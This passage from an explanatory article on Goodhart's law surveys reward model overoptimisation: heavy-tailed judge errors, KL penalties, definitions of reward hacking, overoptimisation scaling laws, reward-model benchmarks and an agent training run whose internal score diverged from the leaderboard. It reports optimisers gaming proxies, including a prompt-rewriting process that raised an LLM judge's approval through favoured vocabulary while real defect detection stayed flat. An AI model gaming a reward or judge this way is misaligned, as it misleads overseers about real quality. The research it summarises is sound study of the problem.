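With r = 0.60 and u = 0.41, this gives 0.29. Stricter selection lowers the correlation further while the average outcome rises:

| Drafts kept | Correlation within the group | Average score | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Top 10% | 0.29 | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| Top 1% | 0.23 | 2.67 | 1.60 |

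So a falling correlation among selected outputs does not by itself prove damage. Three other comparisons are more informative:

- **The outcome at a given score.** The old line predicts an average outcome of 1.05 for the top 10%. If follow-ups on 100 of these drafts average 1.05, the relationship has held. If they average 0.50, the judge has become a worse guide, even though the answers are still better than average.
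- **The prediction errors.** Before selection, outcomes typically missed the line by 0.8 standard deviations. If the misses are now larger, or mostly in one direction, something other than range restriction is at work.
- **The direction of the average outcome.** If it falls as selection gets stricter, the extra selection is doing harm.

These comparisons also need less data than a correlation does. With 100 follow-ups, the average miss has a standard error of 0.08, so the company could easily tell 1.05 from 0.50. A correlation of 0.29 from the same 100 pairs has a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.46.

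The opposite mistake is also possible, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. If a new instruction adds ten points to every judge score, an answer that now scores 80 is as good as one that used to score 70, and only the first comparison would show this.

### How the tails of the error decide the result

The normal distribution is a favourable assumption because it makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a simple model in which

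score = outcome + error

and the error is independent of the outcome. They prove that the effect of strong selection depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose half of the company's drafts solve the customer's problem (outcome 1) and half don't (outcome 0). The judge's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of two thirds, which makes the correlation between score and outcome 0.60. If the error is normally distributed, it is more than four standard deviations above zero in about one in 32,000 drafts. If it follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to the same standard deviation, an error that large occurs in about one in 320 drafts.

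| Drafts kept | Problems solved, normal error | Problems solved, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 20% | 92% | 93% |
| Top 10% | 96% | 91% |
| Top 1% | 99% | 81% |
| Top 0.1% | 99.7% | 67% |
| Top 0.01% | 99.9% | 59% |

The company could hardly tell the two judges apart with moderate selection, but with strong selection one is nearly perfect and the other's choices are getting closer to random again.

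When errors are heavy-tailed, a draft needs a score of about 4.55 to reach the top 0.1%. That takes an error of 3.55 for a draft that solves the problem and 4.55 for one that doesn't. Errors above 3.55 are only about twice as common as errors above 4.55, so about a third of the drafts in the top 0.1% don't solve the problem. When errors are normally distributed, the required score is 2.92, and an error large enough for a draft that solves the problem is more than 300 times as common as one large enough for a draft that doesn't.

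El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same pattern for outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error has an exponential tail, the average outcome rises with selection and then levels off. The correlation among the top scores is then zero, so further selection is useless. They call this weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the average outcome rises and then falls back to where it started. The correlation among the top scores is negative for part of the way, which they call strong Goodhart. A negative correlation within the selected group is therefore a warning sign, unlike one that has only shrunk.

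How much selection weakens the link depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the outcome's. If a few answers are far more valuable than the rest, and the outcome has a heavier tail than the error, very high scores come mostly from very good outcomes. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the correlation between score and outcome among the top scores then approaches 1.

As a rough limit for power-law errors, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where r is the correlation. That is about half for a correlation of 0.90, 14% for 0.99, and 1% for 0.99995. They derived this rule for small errors, and it is too strict for the example above. At a correlation of 0.60 it rules out any selection, yet the share of problems solved rises until the company keeps only about the top 20%.

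### Reward models and heavy tails

The same question arises for reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to score another model's outputs. To keep that other model from exploiting the reward model's errors during training, developers often add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of its outputs has moved from where it was before this training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. The model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence, even though its outputs are no better than before.

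Suppose scores are usually around 1, and the chance that an output scores above t is 1/t³. A model could produce an output that scores above a million once in every 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points, but its divergence from its original behavior would be only about 0.0003. If the chance of scoring above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10, and choosing rarer outputs with higher scores would not reduce it.

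The theorem shows that such a model exists, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will usually find it. They also examined the scores that two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one, from random text, was ambiguous. They then searched for unusually high-scoring texts and found none extreme enough for the trick to work. This is only modestly reassuring, because they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

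### Errors that depend on the outcome

Selecting high scores can lower the average outcome only if the score's error depends on the outcome. When the error is independent, a better answer can pass any threshold with a smaller upward error, so it is at least as likely to be kept as a worse one. Dependence is a realistic worry because a judge might overrate confident answers, and confident answers might be wrong more often.

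Dependence isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case in which outcome and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average outcome among the selected cases is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for outcomes that vary more than the errors, but the formula gives a gain whenever a + c is positive, meaning whenever score and outcome are positively correlated overall. As the threshold rises, the correlation within the selected group falls to zero while the average outcome keeps growing. They call this benign Goodhart.

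In their other example, the errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the outcome, and selection does harm. Outcomes average 1 and can't go below 0, and the judge's errors tend to be largest when the outcome is close to 0. As the threshold rises, the average outcome among the selected cases falls towards 0, the worst possible value. When the error's tail has a shape parameter of 3, doubling a high threshold cuts the average outcome to a quarter. With a shape of 4, a lighter tail, doubling cuts it to an eighth. A lighter tail makes the decline faster here, the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

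El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a still worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the outcome, but its tail is heaviest where the outcome is worst. As selection favors ever higher scores, the average outcome among the selected items falls without limit. A team that checked the average and spread of the judge's error at each level of the outcome would find nothing wrong.

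Light tails don't remove the problem either. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the outcome is normally distributed, and the judge makes normally distributed errors on ordinary answers (those within one standard deviation of the average) but none on the rest. The highest scores then come from ordinary answers with large errors, because excellent answers with equally high scores are rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average outcome of the selected answers approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. Their distributions give 1, because the better ordinary answers need smaller errors to score highly, but the gain is bounded in both cases. If the normal errors were independent of the outcome, the gain would be unbounded.

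A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that selecting on a proxy can yield a very poor option even when the proxy correlates strongly with the true score. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple content recommender and scored each by users' estimated satisfaction. The proxy underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape users' stated preferences. It had a 0.8 correlation with the true score, but the version it ranked highest had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They call the result suggestive because they used a toy model and chose its settings themselves.

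### The demand for an unhackable proxy

One response is to look for a proxy that stays reliable however hard anyone optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how strict this requirement is. The paper studies policies, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation. It calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

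Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1 point, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Whenever this proxy ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set is worth at least as much to the owner.

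If the robot can also act at random, this second proxy fails as well. Always cleaning just the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true score. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times out of ten, earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true score. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Restricting the robot to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't match the true ranking. Choosing between two sets of instructions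 is therefore a much easier case than open-ended training.

This result matters less in practice than it seems to, because it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward over any two policies, however unlikely the optimiser is to encounter them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the company's current assistant. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

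That is closer to what a company needs to know. The answer depends on the starting point, as it did in Neth's model of happiness and beauty.

### A geometric account

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why the true reward often rises and then falls as a policy is optimized for a proxy. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of that reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the true reward and the proxy measures how much they differ.

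In a simplified version with two dimensions, let x be how well an answer solves the problem and y how polished it is. The true reward is x and the proxy is 0.6x + 0.8y. Neither x nor y can be negative, and effort is limited, so 4x + 3y can't exceed 24.

| Point | x | y | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimiser reaches the wall | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Highest possible proxy | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

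The optimiser starts by moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward rises too, because the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. At (3, 4) the optimiser reaches the limit on effort. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along that limit, giving up solutions for polish. Gaining the last 1.4 points of proxy reduces the true reward from 3 to 0. A smaller angle makes such a fall less likely, and with some limits the true reward keeps rising after the optimiser changes direction.

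Karwowski and colleagues tested how often a reversal happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They mixed each true reward with a random one to create proxies at different distances from it, then trained on those proxies with increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a fall isn't inevitable. That percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems.

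They also derive a stopping rule for a team that knows an upper limit θ on the angle. The rule stops the optimiser when the proxy gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, that length is 1 and sin θ is 0.8. The proxy rises by 1 per unit until the optimiser reaches the wall and by 0.28 per unit along it, so the rule stops the optimiser at (3, 4).

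In the simulations, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could fall. If the team underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

### When an imperfect proxy keeps helping

Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from these results. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that every proxy for human intentions is imperfect and that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. They say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimise.

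They are right that ordinary data may not show where the proxy stops tracking the outcome. In the example with two kinds of error, the judges were almost indistinguishable at every cutoff down to the top 20%. If a failure could be irreversible, as with the loss of control that worries them most, waiting to measure it isn't an option.

But harm doesn't follow from imperfection alone. The theorems about strong Goodhart need particular error distributions, and many of them describe the limit of unbounded selection, which a company that chooses among 16 drafts never approaches. Selection on an imperfect proxy keeps helping under several conditions:

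- Scores and outcomes are jointly normal and positively correlated.
- The errors are independent of the outcome, and their tail is light enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the outcome has no upper limit, the average outcome then grows without limit too.
- The errors are independent and heavy-tailed, but the outcome's own tail is heavier still.
- The optimiser stops while raising the proxy still raises the outcome, as at the wall in the geometric example.

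The conditions on tails are hard to verify. Even with the heavy-tailed errors from the example, about 40% of random samples of 300 follow-ups would contain no error above four standard deviations. The company would learn more by using some of those follow-ups on its most strongly selected answers, where large errors are much more likely.

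## Measuring how a reward model holds up under optimisation

A team can find out how strongly it can select on a proxy before results get worse by increasing the selection in steps. At each step, it scores the outputs with both the proxy and an independent measure that the optimiser never used. As long as both average scores rise, the extra selection is helping. When the proxy's average keeps rising but the independent average falls, the team has overoptimised. Most published curves of these two scores are for reward models, because developers train language models against them and so optimise heavily for the scores they give.

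### Drawing the curve

The team first chooses one starting model, one frozen version of the proxy, and a set of prompts that neither was trained on. It keeps these fixed and varies only the optimisation pressure, for example by using best-of-n with n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. For each setting, it plots the two average scores against KL divergence from the starting model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the gap between the two scores depends on their units, so it helps to set the starting model's average to zero on both and divide each score by its standard deviation.

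KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of

ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

Suppose the assistant offers a refund in half of its answers to a certain complaint before training, and in nine out of ten after. If we count only whether an answer offers a refund, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit is named after the natural logarithm). For a real model, the team samples answers from the trained version, looks up the probability each version assigns to each answer, and averages the log ratios.

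For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

It can be derived by ranking every answer the starting model could give by its proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. A single random draft is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n drafts lands at u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 drafts all have to score lower. The log ratio of the second density to the first is therefore ln n + (n − 1) × ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the best draft.

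| Drafts (n) | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. In general it is an upper bound, as Wahi notes. If a model always gives the same answer, picking the best of 1,000 samples causes no divergence, though the formula gives 5.9. Edits to a model's instructions have no such formula. A one-line instruction can change a model's behavior much more than a long one, so the support company would have to use sampled answers to estimate the divergence caused by its weekly rewrites.

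The independent scores cost the most to collect, but if they come from another model, the team can score a whole pool of drafts and compute every point on the curve from it. Suppose one customer has four drafts, and their independent scores are 40, 50, 70 and 60, in order from the judge's lowest-scored draft to its highest. Best-of-1 gets the plain average, 55. There are six ways to choose two drafts. The judge picks its highest-scored draft in three of them, the next in two and the third in one, so best-of-2 gets (3 × 60 + 2 × 70 + 1 × 50)/6, or about 61.7. Best-of-3 gets 62.5 and best-of-4 gets 60. The chosen draft's average judge score always rises with n, but its average independent score peaks at best-of-3.

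If the independent scores come from people, the company can't afford to have every draft reviewed. A cheaper method is to keep the drafts in the order the model wrote them and review only those that beat every earlier draft on the judge's score, because no other draft could be the top scorer among the first n, whatever n is. A set of 64 drafts contains on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 of these, or about 4.7. With 200 questions, experts would review about 950 drafts instead of 12,800.

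The drawback is more noise. If expert scores for drafts of the same answer have a standard deviation of 20, the estimated difference between best-of-16 and best-of-64 has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The company would notice a five-point fall but could easily miss a two-point fall.

### The first careful curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured these curves at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People had often seen quality fall when a model trained too long against a reward model, but nobody had measured this carefully because the human labels would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a stronger reward model, called the gold reward model, as ground truth. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough guide to its size).

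The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

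In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is how fast the gold score rises at the start and β is how strongly the curve bends down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is a divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts. At the peak, the average answer is 1.25 standard deviations better than before. The whole gain would be gone at 25 nats, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion drafts to get there, a practical limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

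Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Their reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where it has an infinite slope that they say is probably wrong.

Larger proxies held up better: β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, and the gold score reached a higher peak. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. With 2,000 comparisons, the proxy's test loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, where guessing gives 0.693. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655.

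A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation against the proxy than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. With only two sizes, this is weak evidence of a general rule.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while each reinforcement learning step starts from where the last one ended. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 6 nats found with best-of-n therefore can't serve as a limit for reinforcement learning. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score.

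Regressional Goodhart with normal noise would only have slowed the rise, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. They think optimisation produced answers unlike the ones the proxy had learned from.

One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten drafts, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". With 100 to 1,000 drafts, the top-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, and with 30,000 it was a description of a pothole. The gold model scored the tornado well below the sponge, but it gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, even though a sponge is the correct answer.

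A gold model also has blind spots. Here the proxies had the same architecture and kind of pretraining as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its blind spots. This overlap would be criterion contamination and would make the proxies look more robust than they are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say their main limitation is that their setup leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want. They also warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

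### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It pushes up the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each compared with its probability under the starting model. The language model thereby acts as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of

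constant × ln(probability now / probability under the starting model)

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids the problem. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each, they tried seven settings of the constant, which controls how far the model can move. The independent measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

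All three methods showed the same rise and fall in quality. When Rafailov and colleagues let the models move far from their starting point, most did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models began to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined. Removing an incentive to write long summaries didn't eliminate this pattern, so length was not the only weakness.

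The reinforcement-learning curve from the OpenAI work fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as that curve. The rise and fall carried over to the new setting, but the data can't determine the exact equation. GPT-4 is also an LLM judge with its own biases, so its win rates against people are still an imperfect substitute for readers' judgements.

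### Other shapes

A hump is common but not inevitable. With the judge whose surplus is always 15 points, for example, more drafts can only help. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible shapes for the true score as pressure grows:

- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

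In their own experiments, they trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Each proxy then chose from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some runs showed the hump, but in others the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, and the best policy was not to select at all.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for methods including best-of-n, the true score has at most one turning point, whatever the relation between the two scores. This would be very convenient, since a team that had found one peak could stop looking. But the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose that drafts in the bottom half of the judge's scores solve the customer's problem, drafts between the 50th and 99th percentiles don't, drafts from there up to the 99.99th percentile do, and the very top ones don't. Then the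 share of problems solved is

0.5ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ

which is 51% for one draft, about 10% for ten, 90% for a thousand and almost zero for a hundred thousand. The curve turns twice.

The claim does hold for best-of-n if the true score, averaged at each level of the proxy, changes direction at most once. That assumption is often fair, and the invented judge above is unusual. But a team can check the assumption only in the range where it has independent scores, so a curve measured up to n = 64 doesn't show what happens at n = 10,000.

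### What more comparisons buy

A company that finds an early peak may want to collect more preference data and train a better reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for the effect of adding data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a 2026 MIT paper by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposes one.

Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 opening messages from people's conversations on Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For each message, a language model wrote 600 answers, which the gold model compared in 300 pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two messages, to 300,000, covering all 1,000.

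Aouad and colleagues tested every proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They raised n in steps to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score at any step. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the pool towards high-scoring answers and is an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they also made the labels noisy, so that about a third of the labels in the largest training set disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

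The best gain grew almost linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training sets, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimiser, the √(ln M) line explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation.

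A line in ln M fits almost as well as one in √(ln M), at 0.990 in the first case, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M and √(ln M) are almost perfectly correlated, so ten points are hardly enough to distinguish them. The statistical tests favor √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The well-supported finding is that gains grow much more slowly than the square root of the number of comparisons.

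The theory behind the square root is a bound on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The symbols have these meanings:

- The gain is the optimised model's average gold score minus the starting model's.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among possible answers.
- K is the KL divergence the optimiser may use.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the chance that any given possible answer is relevant to a given prompt.
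- min{ } means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

Aouad and colleagues consider a very large set of possible answers whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. They show that within a divergence of K, the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The result is reasonable given how best-of-n behaves, since the best of n normal draws averages at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean and the divergence is close to ln n.

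The other half of the bound comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of these are relevant to the next prompt. In this model, the data carry no information about the remaining answers. Even with unlimited optimisation pressure, an optimiser can do no better than choose the best of roughly 2pM answers, which limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

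Whichever limit is lower applies, so more pressure can raise the ceiling only until K reaches ln(1 + 2pM). Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in step with ln(pM). For best-of-n, where the divergence is about ln n − 1, the number of drafts worth considering then grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Here is the effect of 500 times more comparisons for two assumed values of p:

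| | 600 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Useful pressure if p = 1 | 7.1 nats | 13.3 nats |
| Ceiling on the gain if p = 1 | 3.8σ | 5.2σ |
| Useful pressure if p = 0.01 | 2.6 nats | 8.7 nats |
| Ceiling on the gain if p = 0.01 | 2.3σ | 4.2σ |

In both cases the extra data adds about six nats of useful pressure, since ln 500 is 6.2. The ceiling rises by 37% if p = 1 and by 84% if p = 0.01. The rise would be 40% if the gain were proportional to √(ln M). A company that pays for every comparison may find that a poor return.

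At low pressure, more comparisons don't raise the ceiling. Choosing the best of 16 drafts uses 1.8 nats, which is below every limit in the table. More comparisons could still help a company working at this pressure by making its judge more accurate, which would bring the actual gain closer to the ceiling.

The bound explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly achievable using a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the data. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold score. A real reward model makes avoidable mistakes too, so the gold score can peak well before ln(1 + 2pM). The value of p is also unknown for real systems. The formula can therefore help a team judge how much further it might go with ten times the data, but the team still needs a measured curve to know where it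 stands now.

The experiment also has limits. It used a model in place of people throughout. Best-of-n and tilting both work with a fixed pool of answers, so no policy was trained, and reinforcement learning can move a model to answers that would never turn up in such a pool. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test. The variety of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons, so we can't tell from the result what 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts would achieve. The team also chose the best n on the same 128 prompts they used to measure the gain, which slightly overstates it, because a company has to choose n in advance. The gold scores weren't normally distributed in the four prompts they examined, but the predicted trend still appeared.

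### Accuracy tests and the results of training

Drawing a curve for every candidate reward model takes effort, and training a language model on each takes much more, so developers usually choose by a static accuracy test. The test has a fixed set of prompts, each with one good answer and one or more bad ones. The reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the good answer highest.

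*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more demanding tests of reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not been published before. Many earlier tests instead reused prompts from the benchmarks people later use to judge the trained language model, so a correlation between scores on the two could come from the shared prompts.

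Malik and colleagues report that scores on their test correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they call the test only a helpful signal. The reward model also needs to come from the same model family as the language model it trains, or the results can be much worse. Choosing the highest-scoring reward model may therefore produce a worse language model than choosing a lower-scoring one from the matching family.

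Reward models that scored higher on *RM-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark, gave larger best-of-n gains on programming and mathematics problems. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compares a reward model's accuracy with how far the optimised model fell short under the true reward. More accurate reward models generally did better, but results varied widely among those of similar accuracy, and the relationship was weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Rafailov and colleagues studied methods without a separate reward model. Among models of the same size, they found almost no relationship between how often the implicit reward ranked a pair correctly and the model's win rate.

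Part of the explanation is that the benchmark and training use different answers. In training, a reward model scores only answers from the current language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) notes that accuracy on a benchmark's answers can be misleading if those answers differ a lot from the language model's own.

The same paper gives a less obvious reason, which is that an accurate reward model can teach slowly. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on by how much. Suppose a language model gives a good and a bad answer to every prompt with equal probability. A small adjustment in favor of the good answer raises the average reward at a rate of

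0.5 × 0.5 × (score of good answer − score of bad answer)

One reward model gives every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.50. Its accuracy is 100%, and the rate is 0.0025. Another gives good answers 0.9 and bad ones 0.1 on nine prompts out of ten, and reverses the scores on the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, but the average rate is 0.16, which is 64 times as high. With the same step size and the same KL penalty, the language model would learn much faster from the less accurate reward model.

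Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example, but not a reward model that separates answers widely on easy prompts and barely at all on hard ones, because the easy prompts would still dominate training. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the perfectly accurate reward model would still be ideal for it. This is probably one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts training results.

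### Testing against people

In nearly all of these experiments, another model or an automatic check judged the final results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, instead used human votes as the ground truth. They trained a separate copy of one language model on each of several reward models and put the copies on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one.

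Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' test, went with worse results in the votes. This is a reason not to treat a leaderboard as a forecast. It doesn't prove that higher scores go with worse results in general, because the top models have similar scores and each data point requires a full training run, which limits how many there can be.

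Frick and colleagues then built a benchmark meant to predict the votes. It combines about 16,000 human preferences with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Each of those prompts has 32 answers from the same language model, enough to draw a short pressure curve, up to 2.5 nats. The benchmark records the highest average true score on the curve and the average true score at the end. If the final score is lower, overoptimisation has already begun.

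Many reward models did so on a set of programming problems. Their low accuracy in programming may explain why. One reward model, internLM2-7B-Reward, picked the correct answer from a pair 73% of the time in mathematics but only 44% of the time in programming, where guessing would get 50%. Its average over five subjects was 60%. A company that chose it for a coding assistant because of that average would have had a reward model that picked incorrect code more often than correct code.

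Votes still don't measure outcomes, because a visitor to Arena judges an answer on the spot, much as the support company's customers might rate a reply before finding out whether the refund arrived. Wahi reports a 2026 case from a production system that looked for defects, where it was possible to check whether the reported defects were real. An automatic process kept rewriting the system's instructions to raise its scores from an LLM judge. One rewrite raised the share of explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

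## Watching the link during a long run of improvements

A pressure curve describes one starting model and one frozen version of the proxy. Over months of improvements, a team changes its model many times, and its users and proxy may change too. The old curve gradually stops applying, so the team has to keep comparing the proxy with the outcome as it works. Researchers at Amazon published scores from one such run, in which the proxy tracked the outcome for two rounds and then stopped tracking it.

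### Amazon's four rounds

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for an NVIDIA competition. All entrants started from the same open model and tried to make it better at logic puzzles, such as finding the hidden rule behind a set of equations. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked in parallel. Seven tried changes to the training data or method, and one reran the unchanged baseline to show how much results varied by chance. Another agent then rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

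The agents' proxy was an internal score from their own development test. The external score came from the competition's public leaderboard, where the final model ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, scoring 0.86 to the leader's 0.87.

| Round | Internal score | External score | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 | |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.0 |
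| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.09 = 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Opposite signs |

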